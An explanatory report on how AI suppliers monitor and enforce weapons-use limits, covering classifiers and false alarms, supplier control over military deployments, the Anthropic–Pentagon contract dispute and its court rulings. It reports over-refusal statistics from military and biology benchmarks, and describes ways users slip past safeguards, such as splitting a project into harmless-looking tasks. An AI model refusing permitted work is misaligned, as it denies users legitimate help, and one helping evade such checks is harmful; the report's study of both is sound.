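A programmer at a small engineering firm asks an AI model to fix code that tracks a moving vehicle in drone video. The code loses the vehicle whenever trees get in the way. The model's supplier prohibits work on weapon functions, including aiming. The fix would be much the same whether the firm is filming a car rally or building a drone that dives into lorries.

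On a public service, several safeguards can act on this request. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that screen a request before the model answers, filters that screen the answer, and training that makes the model refuse. Many of the filters are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "probably weapons work". Developers also check accounts for patterns of misuse.

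### What the supplier can find out

The model receives the code, including its comments and file names, and anything else the programmer has typed. The supplier's monitoring can also use who pays for the account, which country it is in, and what its users asked for earlier. These clues sometimes show what the code is for. If the same file calculated an angle of impact, the model should refuse, because a film crew has no use for one. A firm that spent last week asking about race timetables and lens filters is probably making a film.

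The supplier can't inspect the finished drone. The programmer may not know what the drone is for either, if his firm sells tracking software to another manufacturer. Even a firm that really makes film drones may sell some to an army, whose soldiers then attach grenades to them.

Sometimes the supplier doesn't know who the user is. KEYT, a television station, reported an example from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. A user with suspected links to the Chinese military thought he was getting help with surveillance from Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but his queries went to Claude. Checking the account holder's identity would probably have led Anthropic to whoever was rerouting the queries, not to the man who wrote them.

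Users can also conceal a project's purpose by dividing it into tasks that look harmless on their own. A supplier therefore has to review an account's activity over time as well as individual requests.

### Five ways to respond

The supplier has more choices than helping or refusing. The table applies five of them to the drone tracker.

| Response | What the programmer gets | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
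|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | An explanation of which rule applies | The text clearly shows weapons work | A wrong guess stops the film crew |
| Answer in part | A general account of why trackers lose objects, but no new code | Textbooks cover the principle, and the risk is in the details | A skilled engineer can do the rest |
| Ask about purpose | A question about what the drone does once it finds the vehicle | An honest answer would settle the matter | He can lie |
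| Verify the customer | Access after the supplier has checked what the firm makes | The firm will make many similar requests | Checks take time, and customers can change their business |
| Log for review | The repaired code, while a record goes to the supplier's staff | One answer can't do much damage | He has the code before anyone reads the record |

Asking users about their purpose is useful even though people can lie. The answer affects how the model should write the code, because a camera drone has to keep its distance from the vehicle it follows and an attack drone has to close in on it. A user who lies also has to make later requests fit the story. If he says he films car rallies and asks the following week how to arm a fuze, the supplier has good evidence that he misled it.

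A model that gives a partial answer should say that it is leaving something out. Otherwise, the programmer may assume that the vague reply is the best the model can do.

If there is no other sign of a weapon, the model should probably ask one question about the tracker, fix the code if the answer makes sense, and log the exchange. This approach would be too lenient for a request to make a germ deadlier, because a single response from the model might do great damage before anyone reviewed it.

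Suppliers can also respond to the customer instead of the request, by sending a warning or suspending the account. Anthropic states in its policy that a block from its real-time safeguards does not by itself indicate a violation. This is sensible because even an accurate monitor may produce mostly false alarms.

### When one request in a thousand breaks the rule

A hypothetical example shows why false alarms are such a problem. A supplier receives one million requests, of which 1,000 break its weapons rule. Its monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

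| | Breaks the rule | Follows the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 flags, or 4.5%, are correct. The monitor rarely flags an ordinary request, but there are 999 ordinary requests for every prohibited one, so wrong flags far outnumber correct ones.

If the supplier blocked every flagged request automatically, it would turn away about 21 legitimate requests for each prohibited one. If its staff spent five minutes reading each flagged request instead, they would need about 1,744 hours, or 218 eight-hour days.

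Catching more violations would barely change the proportion of flags that are correct. A monitor that caught 99% of violations would still be right about only 4.7% of its flags. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that figure to 32%. A drafter can help by publishing clear exemptions, such as one for repairing a weapon to its original specification, so that the monitor's builders know what it should not flag.

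The same monitor's flags are more often right where violations are more common. If one request in ten broke the rule, about 84% of its flags would be right. A supplier can therefore use a cheap monitor to pick out suspicious accounts and have people examine only those closely.

Accounts are usually easier to judge than single requests. With the invented error rates, on average, a customer who makes 100 ordinary requests sets off two false alarms, while one who makes 100 prohibited requests sets off 95 alarms. But this assumes the errors are random. The film company asks every day about tracking vehicles and may set off the alarm each time, so it could look much like the weapons maker. Somebody has to read the requests and record that the company is harmless, so the next reviewer doesn't have to start again.

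Anthropic combines automatic detection with human investigation, and reported that this led it to ban 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and has a chapter on conventional weapons. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) lists cases in China, Russia and Yemen of people developing weapons software or gathering intelligence and supplies for weapons programmes. According to Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026), an Iran-linked operation also used Claude to help target American naval forces.

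These cases show that a supplier can recognise weapons work on its public service, but not that it can do so in time. The missile group in Yemen had already obtained guidance software and run a flight simulation. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable rather than typical, so they don't show how much weapons work its monitoring missed.

Anthropic has since tested its models on related tasks, including finding people from fragments of information and engineering drones to hit a moving target. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) found that models could do some work that had previously required scarce, highly trained experts, and cites this as a reason for safeguards such as a new classifier. Misuse that is discovered late does more harm as models get better at such work.

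### The same request on a Pentagon network

If an officer asked Claude to repair the tracker on a classified network, Anthropic would not find out, because it can't read the military's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic only provides the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. Once the model is running, the company can't change it or shut it down. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch".

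The military version's monitor can't intervene, so training is the only safeguard under Anthropic's control that can stop a request. Anthropic can't adjust that training after delivery. To change the model's behaviour, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before approving.

OpenAI describes a very different arrangement. Under its February agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud and runs its own safeguards, including classifiers that it can update. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". The company believes this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It could also end the contract if the government broke the terms.

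If this works as described, OpenAI knows far more than Anthropic about how the military uses its model. But a classifier that reads only requests and answers can't detect what happens to an answer afterwards. A list of coordinates looks the same whether an officer studies it for an hour or another program sends it straight to a drone. To enforce the limit on autonomous weapons, OpenAI's staff would also need to know which systems receive the model's output. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't explain whether they know this, or whether the people "in the loop" can stop a use they object to.

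This kind of access is risky for the customer, because a supplier that can read military prompts may learn military secrets and could interrupt an operation. The government had justified blacklisting Anthropic largely by claiming that the company had secret access to its deployed models, but backed away from that argument during the lawsuit. Anthropic had no such access, which helped it answer the accusation but also left it unable to enforce its own limits.

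Suppliers have even less control over models that people download and run themselves. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that the developers of these models often have no practical way to detect or remedy misuse. They found that the documentation for only 106 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face referred to a usage policy.

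### What outsiders can check

The evidence that Anthropic lacked access is fairly strong. Although the company had an obvious motive to deny having access, the Pentagon had an equally obvious motive to disprove that denial and offered the court nothing to rebut it.

The same evidence doesn't show whether the military obeyed Anthropic's limits. Anthropic (2026) said in February that "to the best of our knowledge" its two remaining exceptions had not affected any government mission. It can't be much more certain because it can't read the prompts.

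OpenAI's account has not faced the same test. Outsiders can read its description and the published parts of the contract, but they can't inspect the classifiers or question the cleared staff. According to the court's order, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his employees. His remark is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI was a rival that had just won a Pentagon deal as his own company lost its business there. OpenAI accuses other developers of reducing their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies, which is roughly what the court found about Anthropic's military version.

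An independent inspector with a security clearance could settle some of this. The inspector could send test requests through the system and, without revealing any targets, report to Congress how many the classifiers flagged, how many flags a person reviewed, and how many uses the company stopped.

### Refusing too much

Safeguards also block legitimate work. For example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, an incident the government's lawyers raised repeatedly in the Anthropic lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign in the record that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent, or was unhappy with the solution. Still, an email from Anthropic's contract talks with the Pentagon described the issue as "almost resolved".

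Safeguards meant for the general public caused problems for the CDC, an expert agency, and other biologists have similar trouble. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them, and found that they refused significant numbers of routine research tasks but failed to recognise many concealed threats. Models that could reason about the biology sometimes found dangers that simpler filters had missed. A filter that reacts to words instead of the substance of the work can therefore block legitimate research and still miss real threats.

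*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest refusal rates for military work. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that they thought a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions, and sorted the replies into answers, refusals, deflections (vague replies or changes of subject), blank replies and statements that the model lacked the information. The table shows some of the results and omits the last category because it was below 1% for all of these models.

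| Model | Answered | Deflected | Blank | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 6.5% | 12.8% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 54.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 12.8% | 2.1% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 94.7% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2%. The researchers think the blank replies probably came from separate filters, which a supplier could remove for a military customer more easily than it could retrain the model.

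By contrast, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found few outright refusals when it gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-5 Mini, which refused nearly all of the veterans' questions, averaged 94.3% correct on this test.

Most of the difference comes from the questions. The veterans deliberately chose queries that might provoke a refusal, while Johns and colleagues screened their questions for violence and asked mainly what the rules require. Neither result shows how often a model refuses in routine headquarters work. The few refusals Johns and colleagues found tended to concern serious matters, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. Terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some of them, even though the questions were about following the law.

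The veterans' test also counts every refusal as a failure, so a model that answered every request would get a perfect score. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, and their stated goal is zero refusals. A supplier with a weapons rule needs to measure both how often its model refuses allowed requests and how often it answers prohibited ones. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology prompts, includes 15 that a well-behaved model should refuse at least 95% of the time. A supplier could test its weapons rule the same way, with some requests that the model must refuse and others that look similar but are allowed.

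Knight and colleagues tested models on national security topics, including explosives and terrorism. Experts wrote 500 prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards and paired each with a harmless one on a similar subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave relatively little dangerous help, scoring 14 out of 100 for risk, but it refused 21.8% of the harmless prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 1.4% of them but scored 66 for risk. *SSP-Bench* (2026) also found that models that refused more harmful prompts tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a strong correlation of 0.836.

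The trade-off between risk and refusing harmless prompts varies between models, though. In Knight and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o1 scored 22 for risk, only slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it refused 5.2% of the harmless prompts, about a quarter of Sonnet's rate.

Newer models have low risk scores on the same test. Scale AI's current *Fortress* leaderboard lists scores of 13.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 15.6 for Claude Fable 5.2. But the scoring favours suppliers that use outside filters. If a filter blocks a dangerous prompt, the model gets the best possible risk score for it, and a blocked harmless prompt doesn't count as a refusal. A filter that blocked everything would therefore get perfect scores for both risk and refusals. A supplier that tests its own service should count blocked requests as refusals, because the user gets no answer either way.

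Refusing more often doesn't make a model more lawful. *WARBENCH* gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, but Claude's plans followed the law more often (92.0% against 88.5%). The three leading commercial models all refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, which involved similar violence. *WARBENCH* attributes this difference to filters for politically sensitive topics. That may be right, but the researchers had removed country and place names, so the models would have had to recognise the conflict from other details. There were also only 13 post-Soviet scenarios.

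### Signs that a rule is failing

A supplier can look for several signs that its rule isn't working, even if it can't read every request:

- The answer changes when only the wording does. Programmers routinely call the thing they are tracking a "target", so a model that repairs the tracker for a "vehicle" but not for a "target" is applying a rule about vocabulary.
- Customers get more help by saying less. If the model refuses people who mention an army and helps those who leave it out, the rule discourages the honesty on which it depends.
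- Two reviewers who read the same fifty cases often reach different decisions. More training may help, but the definition probably needs work.
- Staff overturn most of the blocks of a particular kind, or grant the same exception every week. The exception should then be part of the rule.
- Flags wait so long for a reviewer that customers have finished their projects by the time anyone reads them.
- The supplier learns about serious violations from journalists or lawsuits instead of its own monitoring.
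- The monitor reports no violations at all. This could mean that every customer is obeying the rule or that the monitor doesn't work, and the supplier can find out which by sending it some prohibited requests of its own.

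## Writing the limits into a military contract

Between December 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon tried and failed to agree on a contract containing two of Anthropic's limits on AI use. The government then blacklisted Anthropic, which sued in two courts. The emails that came out in court show much of what went wrong, so they are useful to anyone drafting a similar contract.

### Three months of emails

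Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a term allowing "all lawful uses" by its staff, contractors and subcontractors.

Amodei and Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, traded emails and draft wording from 4 December to 4 March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei based both limits on Anthropic's training and testing of Claude. The company doubted the model's reliability in weapons and worried that surveillance work could gather more information about Americans than the user intended. On 15 January Amodei sent a detailed explanation of the guardrails he wanted and said he was not "second-guessing" how the department ran its operations.

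Michael disagreed with the whole approach. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes him as calling the guardrails "just not workable" and offering Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. This is a fair objection to an exception for "defensive weapons", but not to an exception for software that can engage only missiles and other munitions in flight.

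On 15 February, Amodei emailed Michael that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" as they exchanged legal language (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). If both sides had marked each of twenty sample uses "allowed" or "not allowed", their answers might have shown whether they disagreed about the uses or only about the wording.

The two sides did disagree about domestic surveillance, and Amodei pointed out that American law permits some of it. Coinlive reports that he told his staff in a memo that the Pentagon had asked late in the talks to delete a clause on acquiring and analysing data in bulk. This is only one side's account, but both sides would have reason to care about the clause. A ban on "collecting" Americans' data would not stop a model from analysing location records that an agency had bought from a data broker. A ban on analysing any bulk data, however,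 could block ordinary foreign intelligence, because phone records from a foreign capital will include some American tourists.

### The missile question

The best-known disagreement was over a hypothetical missile attack. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that a question arose in December about whether Anthropic would refuse to help because of its ban on autonomous weapons. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that officials should check with the company during the attack, while people familiar with Anthropic's view said it had offered an exception for missile defence. A company spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said every draft Anthropic proposed would have allowed missile defence.

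In a declaration to the court, Michael gave an account similar to the administration's. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. In his memo justifying the blacklisting, he described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits.

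Both accounts could be partly true. A company might offer a written exception for missile defence and a phone number for unforeseen cases, and a general might take in only the phone number. The contract drafts are better evidence than anyone's memory of a meeting. If they all allowed missile defence, as Anthropic says, the Pentagon would not have needed to call the company about an incoming missile.

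Michael's concern about time was still reasonable. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes him as saying that the military might have 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which is too little time for any company to give a considered answer by phone. Anthropic replied in its lawsuit that it had not tested Claude for such work. An exception written in advance removes the delay but doesn't make an untested model more reliable.

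Michael also objected that exceptions can't cover future uses, because nobody can predict them all. This is a strong argument against a contract that lists what the customer may do, but a weaker one against Anthropic's proposal, which banned two uses and allowed all others. A new way to route supply ships, for example, would have needed no exception. The objection applies mainly to new uses that one of the two bans would cover, such as an automatic defence against a kind of weapon that doesn't exist yet.

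### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

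Amodei refused on 26 February. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying that the Pentagon's latest wording "made virtually no progress" on either limit.

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation in a post. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounting.

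The formal designations were dated 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed the two sides had been very close to a deal.

### Two statutes, two courts

The Pentagon had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

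| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |

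In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at hidden acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly.

She also found that the department had skipped required steps. The law required Hegseth to decide that no less intrusive measure would work and to tell Congress which ones he had considered, but his letters didn't discuss any. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company.

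Lin's broadest finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this because the limits had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

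The "very close" email also counted against the government. Its lawyers told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If officials believed that, a contract would not have made them safer, and it is hard to see why they were still pursuing one. Michael could have had an innocent reason to send the email if he thought a deal might remove the risk that worried him.

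Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had not acted or had taken only temporary steps. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Thayer objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

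The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to that concern. In April, during the war with Iran, it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a conflict. Lin's earlier temporary order concerned the other designation and stayed in force, although some reports described the D.C. Circuit's decision as reversing it.

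At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could justify the designation. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

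The court ruled two to one for the government, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems, by the department or its contractors, posed a risk covered by the law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job, and that he had not violated the statute or the Constitution.

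There is a good argument for the majority's result. Hegseth is responsible for what happens if a model fails in battle, and judges are poorly placed to predict whether it will. A customer that can't fully inspect a product also has some reason to be wary of a supplier that considers certain lawful uses wrong. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining difference between Anthropic and its rivals was trust, which the department lost during an argument over contract terms. Other suppliers could reasonably worry that they would lose more than the contract if they bargained hard.

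Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". The petition was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

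The two rulings can both stand because they concern different designations. Under them, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain but cannot forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded in California that no statute authorised that wider ban. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise.

### What the contract has to settle

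A better contract might not have prevented the dispute, since the Pentagon had decided to demand the same standard from every supplier. But a contract can settle several of the matters the two sides argued about. The table shows what each side stood to lose if the contract left those matters unsettled. Some of these fears appear in the court papers, and others are inferred from each side's positions.

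| Matter | Anthropic's fear | The Pentagon's fear |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Analysis of purchased data won't count as surveillance | Missile defence will count as autonomous warfare |
| Doubtful cases | The military will always decide in its own favour | A company will veto an operation |
| Emergencies | Every urgent task will become an exception | Nobody will answer the phone in time |
| Changes in law | A new rule will permit what the limit was meant to prevent | An old limit will block a use nobody foresaw |
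| Subcontractors | A partner will ignore the limits | The limits will reach military systems through another firm |
| Audit | The company will never learn of a breach | The company will hide a change in a new model |
| Exit | Refusal will bring punishment as well as a lost contract | A model that troops depend on will disappear |

#### Definitions

"Lethal autonomous warfare" is too vague for a contract. A drafter could instead write that the model may not direct force at a person, or at a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft, unless a human has approved that target. This would let the model intercept missiles automatically. If a crewed bomber were ten minutes away, a human would have to approve attacking it, but ten minutes should be long enough.

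The surveillance limit could prohibit the model from building or searching profiles of Americans using data the government collected or bought in bulk, unless a court has approved a search for a named person. An exception could let analysts process a foreign dataset that includes some Americans' records if they first remove the ones they can identify as American. They would miss some, so the contract should specify what happens when the model finds one.

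#### Doubtful cases and emergencies

Michael wanted the government, not individual technology companies, to have the final say, according to a person who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A compromise would give the government the final say on everything outside the two limits and send disputes about the limits to a small panel with security clearances. The panel might have five days for a general question and four hours for a planned operation. The contract must also say what happens if the panel misses the deadline. Treating silence as approval would let the military gain permission by asking in the middle of the night, when the panel is unlikely to answer in time, but treating it as refusal would let the company block an operation by doing nothing. A third person, agreed in advance, could decide instead.

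No one who negotiated the contract should sit on the panel. Michael led the talks and wrote the risk assessment, and The Next Web notes that his financial disclosures showed he had held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. The other side would find it hard to trust even a fair decision from someone in that position.

The contract also needs a safe way for the supplier to ask questions. The government complained, among other things, that an Anthropic executive had questioned a military use of Claude in a conversation with another software supplier. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted the model's ability, the operation's legality or something else, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. If the contract had named one person on each side to handle such questions, the government might not have treated a casual remark as evidence of a security threat.

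A panel cannot act in time when a missile arrives in 90 seconds, so the contract must already include an exception for emergencies. The exception should cover only munitions in flight during an attack under way. The military could report each use within three days, and the exception could lapse after 24 hours unless both sides renew it. Without a time limit, an entire war could count as an emergency. The supplier should also state which emergency uses it has never tested, so that commanders know what they are relying on.

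#### Changes in law

OpenAI's ban on autonomous weapons depends on what law or policy requires, so a drafter who wants a fixed limit should describe the prohibited act without mentioning the law. But a fixed limit can stay in force after the reason for it is gone. If a limit is based on reliability, the contract should therefore state the test for ending it, which also commits the company to lifting the limit once the test is met. Anthropic says it offered to work with the department on making autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the department did not accept.

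#### Subcontractors

Because the Pentagon often used Claude through other companies' platforms, a contract should require each contractor to pass the same limits on to the next and to tell the military that they apply. Otherwise an officer may buy a planning tool without knowing that its use is restricted.

The contract should also distinguish a model running inside a military system from work that people produced earlier with its help. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced a compliance crisis over products containing work Claude had helped with. If Claude wrote part of a payroll program two years ago, removing Claude from the contractor's computers doesn't remove that code. The contract could require the contractor to test such code, but not to rewrite it.

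#### Audit

Each side can check only part of what worries it. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model, which partly addresses its fear of hidden changes, and the contract could also forbid the supplier from replacing a model without a new test. An inspector with a security clearance could look for breaches that Anthropic can't see, but only if the contract gives the inspector access to the records and specifies who the inspector will report breaches to.

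#### Exit

Amodei repeatedly made a reasonable offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that an official admitted replacing Claude quickly would be hard because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. A contract could entitle both sides to six months' notice, let the military keep running the model during that time, and keep the limits in force until the last copy is gone.

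A clause could also state that if the supplier refuses to change the limits, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract. The clause probably couldn't stop a defence secretary from using a national security statute, though it might help the supplier in court later. Anthropic estimated that if the full blacklisting took effect, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. A company that can't survive such a loss should decide before negotiating which limits it would give up.

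Michael said on a podcast that he wanted all the leading companies on "the same exact terms" (Fortune, 2026). Identical terms make it easier to replace a supplier that leaves, but harder for one company to negotiate a limit that its competitors haven't asked for.
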